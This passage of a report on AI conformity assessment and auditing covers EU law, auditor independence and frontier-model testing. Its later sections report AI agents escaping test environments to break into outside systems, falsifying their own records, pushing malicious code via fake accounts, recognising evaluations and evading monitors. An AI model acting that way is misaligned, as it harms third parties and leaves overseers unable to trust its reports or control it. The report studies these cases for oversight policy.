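| Intended for | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Developers, mainly of high-risk systems | Developers of certain high-risk systems, mostly biometric |
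| Subject | How the organisation manages AI | How the developer keeps its systems within the law | The developer's quality management system and the technical documentation of a particular system |
| Who checks | A certifier, preferably accredited | The developer itself, or a notified body where the law requires one | A notified body |
| Testing of the system | Not normally | The developer plans and records its own tests | The notified body can demand tests or run them |
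| Effect under the AI Act | None | Presumption of compliance with the parts of Article 17 it covers | A certificate that allows the developer to sign its declaration and add the CE marking |

A developer that cares mainly about the European market should probably start with EN 18286 and add 42001 if customers ask for it. For a hospital or bank that only uses AI, 42001 is a better fit because the European standard is written for developers.

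### Why a 42001 certifier can't simply do the EU assessment

EU laws don't specify which standard an accreditation body must use to judge a future notified body, so countries could choose different ones. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, was concerned that this would make accreditations hard to compare and let some assessors qualify more cheaply than others. It therefore selects one preferred standard for each assessment procedure. Its members have had to use these standards since April 2023, unless the authority that designates notified bodies has published a different choice.

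European co-operation for Accreditation (EA)'s *EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project* (2026) selects ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, for Annex VII. EA's reason is that Annex VII involves "more than just a QMS audit", because the assessor also examines the technical documentation. EA reserves ISO/IEC 17021-1 for procedures such as module H, in which the assessor approves the manufacturer's quality system without examining each design, and still requires auditors who know the product.

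A 42001 certifier is accredited under 17021-1, which shows that it can audit an organisation, but not that it can decide whether a face-recognition system is accurate enough. European co-operation for Accreditation also notes that a body working under 17065 must meet the relevant requirements for laboratories when it tests. A 42001 certifier that wants to do Annex VII work therefore has to prove additional skills, and a member state still has to designate it as a notified body.

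### What countries recognise when they recognise each other's work

Accreditation bodies that pass their peers' evaluation sign an agreement to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. A bank in Germany can therefore give a certificate from a certifier accredited in Singapore the same weight as one from a certifier accredited in Germany, but neither the bank nor a regulator has to. The agreement covers the competence of certifiers and can't change what the law requires in either country.

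Governments can go further through a trade agreement. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) helps the European Commission negotiate such agreements, including the EU-Canada agreement (CETA), according to EA's *Relations with European Commission*. Under CETA's rules on conformity assessment, a Canadian body can check some kinds of product against EU requirements before they leave Canada. This saves the manufacturer time and travel, but the product must still meet the same EU rules.

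Article 39 of the AI Act allows the same for AI. An assessor established outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU, and if the assessor meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. An agreement therefore doesn't help a laboratory that sells consulting to the developers it assesses. Under the Act's recitals, the Commission should seek such agreements. An agreement made before the Act may not be enough, because these agreements list the products they cover. The EU's 1998 agreement with the United States, for instance, covers telecommunications equipment and some other goods.

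An assessor without an agreement can still take part by setting up a company in a member state and seeking designation there, which is presumably why BSI, a British company, went to the Dutch accreditation body. The assessor can also work as a subcontractor. A notified body may hire a foreign laboratory for particular tests if the developer agrees and the laboratory meets the same requirements, but the notified body remains fully responsible for the result.

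Subcontracting works because testing a system is separate from approving it. A laboratory might find that a system recognised 94% of the faces in a given set of photographs. If the laboratory is competent, that finding remains true in any country. Approving the system means deciding that 94% is good enough for a particular use and population under a particular law. Another country can accept the measurement and still reach a different decision because its law is stricter or because the photographs don't resemble its population.

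### A Singapore company sells in Germany

Suppose a company in Singapore makes software that infers callers' emotions from their voices, so that call centres can pass angry customers to experienced staff. It has a 42001 certificate from a certifier accredited in Singapore. Singapore has adopted 42006 as a national standard (Singapore Standards eShop, *SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). The company also has a laboratory report on the software's accuracy and results from AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary testing framework. It wants to sell the software to German insurers in early 2028, after the high-risk rules for such systems take effect.

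The company must first check that the product is legal. The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The software is allowed to analyse the customers, but if it also scores the mood of the call-centre staff, the company must remove that feature. The company's certificate could be valid even if the product were illegal in Germany.

Emotion recognition is a high-risk use, so the company needs an Annex VII assessment unless the missing technical standards, or a substitute for them, are available by then.

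| What the company has | What carries over | What it must do again or add |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Its value to customers who ask for one | Have the notified body approve its quality management system under Article 17 |
| Procedures and records behind the certificate | Most of the material on responsibilities, risk, data and suppliers | Fill the gaps against EN 18286, such as reporting serious incidents to EU authorities |
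| Laboratory report on accuracy | The measurements, if they concern the version on sale | Test on German speakers, including different ages and accents |
| AI Verify results | Supporting evidence for the technical file | Set thresholds under Article 9 before testing, and show that the system meets them |
| Technical documents written for Singapore customers | Descriptions of the design and training data | Reorganise and complete them as the Act requires |
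| A certifier that knows the company | Nothing, unless it is also a notified body with the right designation | Hire a notified body designated for emotion recognition |

The tests on German speakers will probably cost the most. Article 10 requires data that suit the place and setting where people will use the system, and a model trained on Singaporean voices may mistake an ordinary German tone for anger. A certificate about the company's management cannot show whether the model makes this mistake.

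The company must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, register the system in the EU database, sign the declaration of conformity and add the CE marking. Before putting the software on the market, its importer must check that the assessment took place and the documents exist.

A US company with the same product would face almost the same list. Its 42001 certificate would come from a certifier approved by a US accreditation body, and a statement that it follows NIST's framework would again be useful background with no legal effect. If either company sold exam-scoring software instead, it could assess the system itself, without a notified body. It would still have to do the rest of the work in the table, and no outside assessor would tell it if it had relied too heavily on its certificate.

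## Choosing an assessor and checking its independence

Accredited certifiers are subject to some outside checking. Many AI assessors have no accreditation, so anyone relying on their work has to check them directly. An assessor's past reports and its staff's experience give some idea of its competence. Independence is harder to judge because it depends on the assessor's contract with its client. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually share non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

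An assessor labeled "third-party" may still be hired by the company it assesses, because definitions of the term differ. Groves and colleagues use it only for assessors that have no contract with the company, such as those a government appoints. They call an assessor that the company hires "second-party", while ISO would call it third-party if it were otherwise independent. Under the stricter definition, most firms that sell third-party AI audits are second-party assessors.

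### What to ask

| Question | What to ask for | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor? | The name of the person who decided, and any previous assessors | The company replaced an assessor that had found problems |
| Who pays it? | The amount and timing of payments, including free use of models | One client supplies much of the assessor's income |
| What may it see? | A list of the data, models, records and staff it could reach, and of any requests the client refused | The client selected the evidence |
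| What may it publish? | The contract's clauses on review, redaction and approval | The client can block the report |
| What else does it sell to the client? | Fees for consulting, software and training in recent years | The assessor is checking a system it helped to design |
| Who checks its work? | Its accreditation, or the results when somebody else repeated its tests | Nobody has ever repeated them |

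An assessor whose independence is in doubt can still produce useful findings. If it has a strong reason to please its client but reports a serious fault, the fault is probably real. Its favourable conclusions deserve less weight.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an assessor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories must have an outside firm audit their pollution each year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

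The new system changed several things together:

- Each plant received an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

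Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the normal variation between plants, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

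Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the system seems to have mattered more than the auditors' character. All of them already held the regulator's certification, which had not prevented the false readings. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

### How far the result carries over to AI

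The law limits how much dust a chimney may emit, and that amount can be measured. If a second team gets a very different reading soon afterwards, someone has probably made a mistake or lied. But two laboratories that measure bias in a hiring tool can disagree honestly because they chose different definitions or test data. An AI assessor who wants to please a client can therefore pick the most flattering measure instead of inventing a number, and a back-check that used the same measure would confirm the result.

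The Gujarat system would work best for AI where the rules fix the calculation in advance. In New York City's bias audit, for example, a second team could recompute the selection rates from the same records. A back-check of a chatbot would be harder, because the developer would have to preserve the exact version and settings that the assessor tested. For questions such as whether a model might deceive its users, assessors have no measurement like Gujarat's dust readings. Random assignment and central payment would still weaken the incentive to be lenient, but nobody could measure by how much.

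Gujarat also had a regulator that could shut a plant down, which gave owners a reason to respond to an honest report. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Better auditors would not fix a law that covers too little, and the paper argues that New York's audit law is too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

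Random assignment needs enough assessors who can replace one another. Gujarat had many firms that could measure dust, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier models. These people specialise in different risks, so random assignment might send an expert on biological weapons to test a model for deception.

### Boeing's own inspectors

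Some assessors have ample expertise and access but little independence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs but doesn't have enough staff to check every part, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to it. Under a programme it created in 2005, a manufacturer such as Boeing could select and manage them itself.

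Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software had acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. In 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Boeing's authorised employees had conflicts of interest and had failed to pass important information to the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure.

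A committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's practice of delegating work to company employees was sound and should be improved rather than replaced. Congress also kept delegation, but at the end of that year it required the FAA to approve the employees who do the work and prohibited managers from interfering with them. Legislators were trying to keep the employees' knowledge while reducing the company's control over them.

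AI policy may face the same choice. According to CDT, some proposals would place outside assessors inside AI companies, where they could have almost as much access as Boeing's employees did. To avoid Boeing's problem, someone other than the company would have to choose the assessors, pay them and decide whether they kept their jobs.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026),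 shows how complicated the question of independence can be.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. Its website says it is funded by donations, accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. The credits didn't pay salaries, but without them the team would have had to find the money elsewhere or analyse much less material. They also tied the work to OpenAI's technology. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR says it cannot rule out that the model lied in some of its analysis.

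OpenAI also influenced what the investigators could examine. It set the dates they would cover, and the agreed terms excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. It first supplied about 285 agent transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196, and METR revised its report substantially. The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was off limits to its own researchers too. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had supplied data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any requests.

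The terms of the inquiry let OpenAI remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. In return, METR could say whether the redactions hid anything important. It said they did not, except where the text indicated otherwise. Other developers and assessors should copy this clause because it lets readers know whether the missing material matters without revealing it.

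OpenAI's ordinary contracts are more restrictive. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require an assessor to get written approval before publishing, and treat the contract's terms as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy and never makes payment depend on the results. In its review of one of OpenAI's risk assessments, METR (2025) removed a reference to an unpublished draft at the company's request, but says its conclusions did not change. However, the contracts would also let OpenAI withhold approval because it found the results embarrassing.

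Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure on an assessor, but an assessor that needs to be invited back still has a reason to be tactful. In a footnote to METR's report, the investigators acknowledge that METR needs good relationships with developers, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They say this affected some judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. METR's founder, posting online as elizabethbarnes, has also written that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

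METR found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, knowing that it was outside their assigned tasks, and that some had learned to falsify parts of their own records. Findings this critical make it hard to believe that OpenAI had bought a favourable verdict. The more serious limitation is the report's scope, which left out whether the company's managers had done their jobs and whether its safeguards had worked.

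### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company cited how he communicated with METR but gave no further details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

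OpenAI disputes this. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not publicly explain what each person had done.

Without the details, an outsider can't tell who is right. A company must be able to discipline staff who leak secrets, even to an assessor, because some information could help a thief or an attacker. The researchers could have been honest about their motives and still have broken a rule. But the dispute is bad for assessment either way. METR's investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, and an employee who fears dismissal may tell the next investigator less. The three researchers said they feared that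 OpenAI's messages about their removal had already discouraged open disagreement.

A written protocol, agreed before an assessment begins, would protect both the company and the assessor. It could cover which employees may speak, which subjects are off limits and who decides in doubtful cases. Employees who followed it would have a defence if a manager objected later.

### Do outsiders see too little?

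Companies can reply that an independent assessor will know too little to be useful. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off in which outside auditors may lack critical data and internal ones may have conflicts of interest. OpenAI, for example, ran large experiments that few outside laboratories could afford, to estimate how dangerous a model could become if criminals retrained it. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiments, and changed some of the work in response.

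The METR inquiry supports this argument. Nobody could have reconstructed the attack from public information, and the report improved each time OpenAI supplied more data. But relying on cooperation gives the developer power over the assessor, because the developer can cooperate less next time. Brundage and colleagues think assessors may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access. That is a reason to give assessors a legal right to the evidence, as Illinois does for its compulsory audits.

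Outsiders can also learn a lot about a system without the company's permission. They can send a hiring tool matched CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, or ask a public chatbot the same medical question in several languages. They can't tell from these tests why a system fails, but the company has no say in which questions they ask.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
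|---|---|---|
| Payment by a fund or regulator | The assessor no longer needs to please the company to earn its fee | The company may still control access |
| Rotation | No assessor can count on keeping a client indefinitely | The next client still chooses and pays |
| Access rights | The company can't punish a critical assessor by withholding evidence | The assessor may lack the skill to interpret the evidence |
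| Protection for outside researchers | People whom the company did not choose can look for faults | They see only what the public can see |
| Professional licensing | A careless or dishonest assessor can lose its livelihood | A licence doesn't supply a reliable test |

**Payment.** Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of money for assessments, including insurers, funds run by regulators, industry levies and payments from large customers. They consider insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Two of the paper's authors work for an AI insurance business. The argument holds only for losses that the policy covers, so an insurer that excludes discrimination claims has little reason to pay for a good bias test. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a funding model yet because the evidence is limited.

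There is enough evidence to try the Gujarat arrangement now for tests that a second team can repeat. The developer could pay a fixed fee into a fund, and a regulator could assign the assessor and order back-checks. In the EU, developers already can't choose the assessor for the few systems for which the AI Office must arrange an assessment.

Financial auditing rules require rotation of either the audit firm or the person leading the audit. EU law generally makes listed companies, banks and insurers change their audit firm after ten years, with possible extensions. In the United States, a listed company can keep the same firm, but the lead partner must change after five years. A new assessor may notice problems the old one had learned to overlook, but needs time to understand the system. For frontier AI, rotating individuals seems more practical than rotating firms, because there are so few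 assessment organisations to rotate between.

**Access and protection.** Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation in a 2022 paper, *Outsider Oversight*. They concluded that audits were unlikely to make companies accountable without institutions that let outsiders take part effectively. Outside researchers who test a model without an invitation can breach its terms of use by creating false accounts or probing its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for these researchers, provided they follow established good practice. The safe harbours that state legislators considered would have protected developers instead.

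**Licensing.** California will register AI auditors without examining them, and the United Kingdom is still building its planned AI assurance profession. Groves and colleagues found that practitioners disagreed about who should certify them. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US listed companies. The new body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an assessor's accreditation. An assessor that could lose its accreditation or be sued for careless work would have a reason to resist a demanding client. Experience with certified auditors in Gujarat suggests that these threats work only if someone also repeats the assessor's measurements.

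## Testing the most capable general-purpose models

Even a skilled, independent assessor would find a frontier model hard to certify, because its developer can't list in advance everything people will do with it. An assessor can test a hiring tool on the one task it performs, but a frontier model might write software for one customer, answer a medical question for another and work unattended as an agent for a third.

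The model also changes often. A developer may retrain it, alter its safety filters or connect it to new tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds.

There is also no agreed pass mark for how much help a model may give to someone building a weapon, although China sets one for chatbots' answers. Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than they can rule one out. If a tester fails to get a model to produce a working cyberattack, someone with more time or skill might still succeed.

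### What the laws require

The EU, California and New York regulate how developers manage severe risks, and none sets a score that a model must reach.

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ computing operations in training, or designation by the Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | As in California |
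| What the developer must test | The model, with up-to-date methods that include simulated attacks | Catastrophic risks, against thresholds the developer sets | As in California |
| Who tests | The developer and, under the Code, usually outside evaluators too | The developer, which must disclose any use of outside evaluators | As in California |
| What the public sees | Under the Code, summaries of the safety framework and model reports where these help to reduce risk | The safety framework and a report on each new model | As in California |
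| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The AI Act calls the models above its threshold "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The article is short, so the Commission published the details in a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show the AI Office that it complies in another adequate way.

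Under the Code, signatories always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. They decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, but must justify the decision to the AI Office in a report on each model.

Under the Code, independent outside evaluators should also test for these risks, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. It can also do so if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers may have good grounds to use the second exception, and the rule would then allow less checking when evaluators are most overstretched.

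Signatories must also decide which of their own staff are responsible for these risks. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published by DG CNECT, the Commission's technology department, lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. After an incident, a regulator can use a signatory's allocation to find out who was supposed to prevent it.

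California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months by default. A developer can comply without hiring an outside evaluator, as long as it discloses that it didn't use one. Illinois will require an outside audit of the developer's compliance.

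The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought most of the text into line with California's. The main remaining differences are New York's shorter reporting deadline, higher penalties for repeat violations and new state office to oversee the developers.

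### Government testers and the power to block a release

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. The institute tests models before and after release and helps developers strengthen their safeguards, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It also works with the country's cybersecurity centre and defence scientists, who know about threats that a private assessor might not.

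CAISI, its US counterpart, belongs to the Commerce Department and tests models for similar national security risks. Both bodies can test unreleased models only when developers agree to give them access, and neither can stop a release. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Crowell. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to *President Trump Signs Executive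 Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The same month, however, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. They were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). In July, the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) described officials choosing which companies could use new models early. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

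The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. That seems fair, because a developer that has watched the government remove a competitor's models has good reason to cooperate. But a licensing system normally has published criteria, and this one did not. CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had completed the framework in August but not released it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models.

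The public may also learn less from the official tests. In June the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's evaluators to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Secrecy is reasonable for instructions that would help an attacker, but it is harder to justify for general findings that a hospital or bank could use when choosing a model.

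### Four levels of assurance

Private auditors can publish more, but a reader needs to know how deeply they looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level and duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, used through an interface with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; key staff | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only expert prompting reveals; staff who ignore written procedures; any deliberate concealment |
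| AAL-2, moderate: several months or more | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training records, safety documents, records of decisions, staff in several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high: several years | All models and their internal workings, training data, live monitoring, and anything else the auditor asks for | The company's safety claims hold for all its major training runs and releases | Sophisticated deception; flaws that nobody in the industry knows about |
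| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident records, computer hardware, and sites that several separate teams inspect without warning | The company is not hiding anything important about its risks | Unknown, since nobody can yet carry out such an audit |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those with the most advanced models. In January 2026, it estimated that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. According to the paper, even AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

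Some published reviews fall below the lowest assurance level. In October, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they relied on the internal report alone and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR kept its conclusions. A review like this can find gaps in the company's reasoning but can't verify the facts in the report. "Reviewed by METR" could describe this exercise or METR's much closer inquiry at OpenAI, so readers would learn more from the assurance level than from the auditor's name.

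The levels measure access and effort, and an auditor with plenty of both can still be using a test that doesn't work.

### Models that notice the test

An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as its developer intends when it has an opportunity not to. For example, testers might ask an agent to repair some software after leaving a password where the agent could misuse it. The test is informative only if the agent would behave the same way in a real job.

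In December 2026 the UK institute reported that this assumption was weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

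The model may raise the possibility that it is being tested and then carry on as usual, so the 96% is not the share of runs in which it behaved differently. Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, examines tests in which investigators looked at the model's internal activity. They found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

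Suppose, for example, that 100 of every 1,000 models would do something dangerous in real use, and that a safe model passes a test 99% of the time.

- If dangerous models don't recognise the test, perhaps 20 of the 100 pass, along with 891 safe ones. About 2% of the models that pass are dangerous, so the test has reduced the risk from 10% to 2%.
- If dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, perhaps 95 pass. Almost 10% of the models that pass are then dangerous, and the test has told the buyer almost nothing.

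A failed test is still informative. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, although AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

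Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this was an innocent mistake. When the researchers recreated the test, the model gave invalid reasons for believing the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think that nothing is real.

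XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the recreated test, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the improvement. This is the main question for a company deciding whether to use the newer model, and the test results alone can't answer it.

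Monitoring a model in real use avoids part of the problem, because the work is real even if the model suspects a test. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one experiment, models were told to break out of a weak simulated enclosure while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

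Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful, because a model that can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down could recognise a test without leaving any written sign. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The equivalent for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

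### The 2026 incidents and the reporting rules

If tests before release can miss dangerous behaviour, quick reports of what happens later matter more. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several outside organisations, and these cases show how much the reporting rules would cover.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

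Anthropic announced similar cases on 30 July. It had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which staff found only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. In all four incidents, an outside partner had built the test, and the model was told that it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

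| Incident | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Report within five days if it was a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably no duty to report, since nobody was hurt |
| Hugging Face | Report within five days, if the AI Act covers internal tests | A duty only if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's four incidents | As for Hugging Face | Probably no duty to report |

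California's rule does not cover most of these incidents because it defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the threshold for a catastrophic risk is as high as in Illinois. The Hugging Face case might instead qualify as deception of the developer, because some agents falsified parts of their own records, but OpenAI could argue that this did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's 72-hour deadline would make little difference, because the state adopted much the same definition.

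The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it. Anthropic could have met a five-day deadline for the January incident and still reported it seven months after it happened. A developer that searches its records carefully will have more to report than one that doesn't, so a low number of reports could mean either that the developer's models are safe or that it searched poorly.

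Neither rule would have ensured that Australia heard quickly about the Medicare incident. Developers report to the AI Office or to a state agency, which may be on a different continent from the organisation that was attacked. A better rule would cover any unauthorised access to an outside system, even if no one was hurt, and require the developer to tell the victim as well as the regulator. The victim needs to know first because it can change its passwords.

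In October the European Commission began to test its powers by sending OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins. It had decided that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still saying publicly that it was assessing the replies.

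The companies' best defence may be the AI Act's exemption for research, which covers the testing and development of a model before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of real-world testing describes a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't fit an accidental escape. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents at all, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

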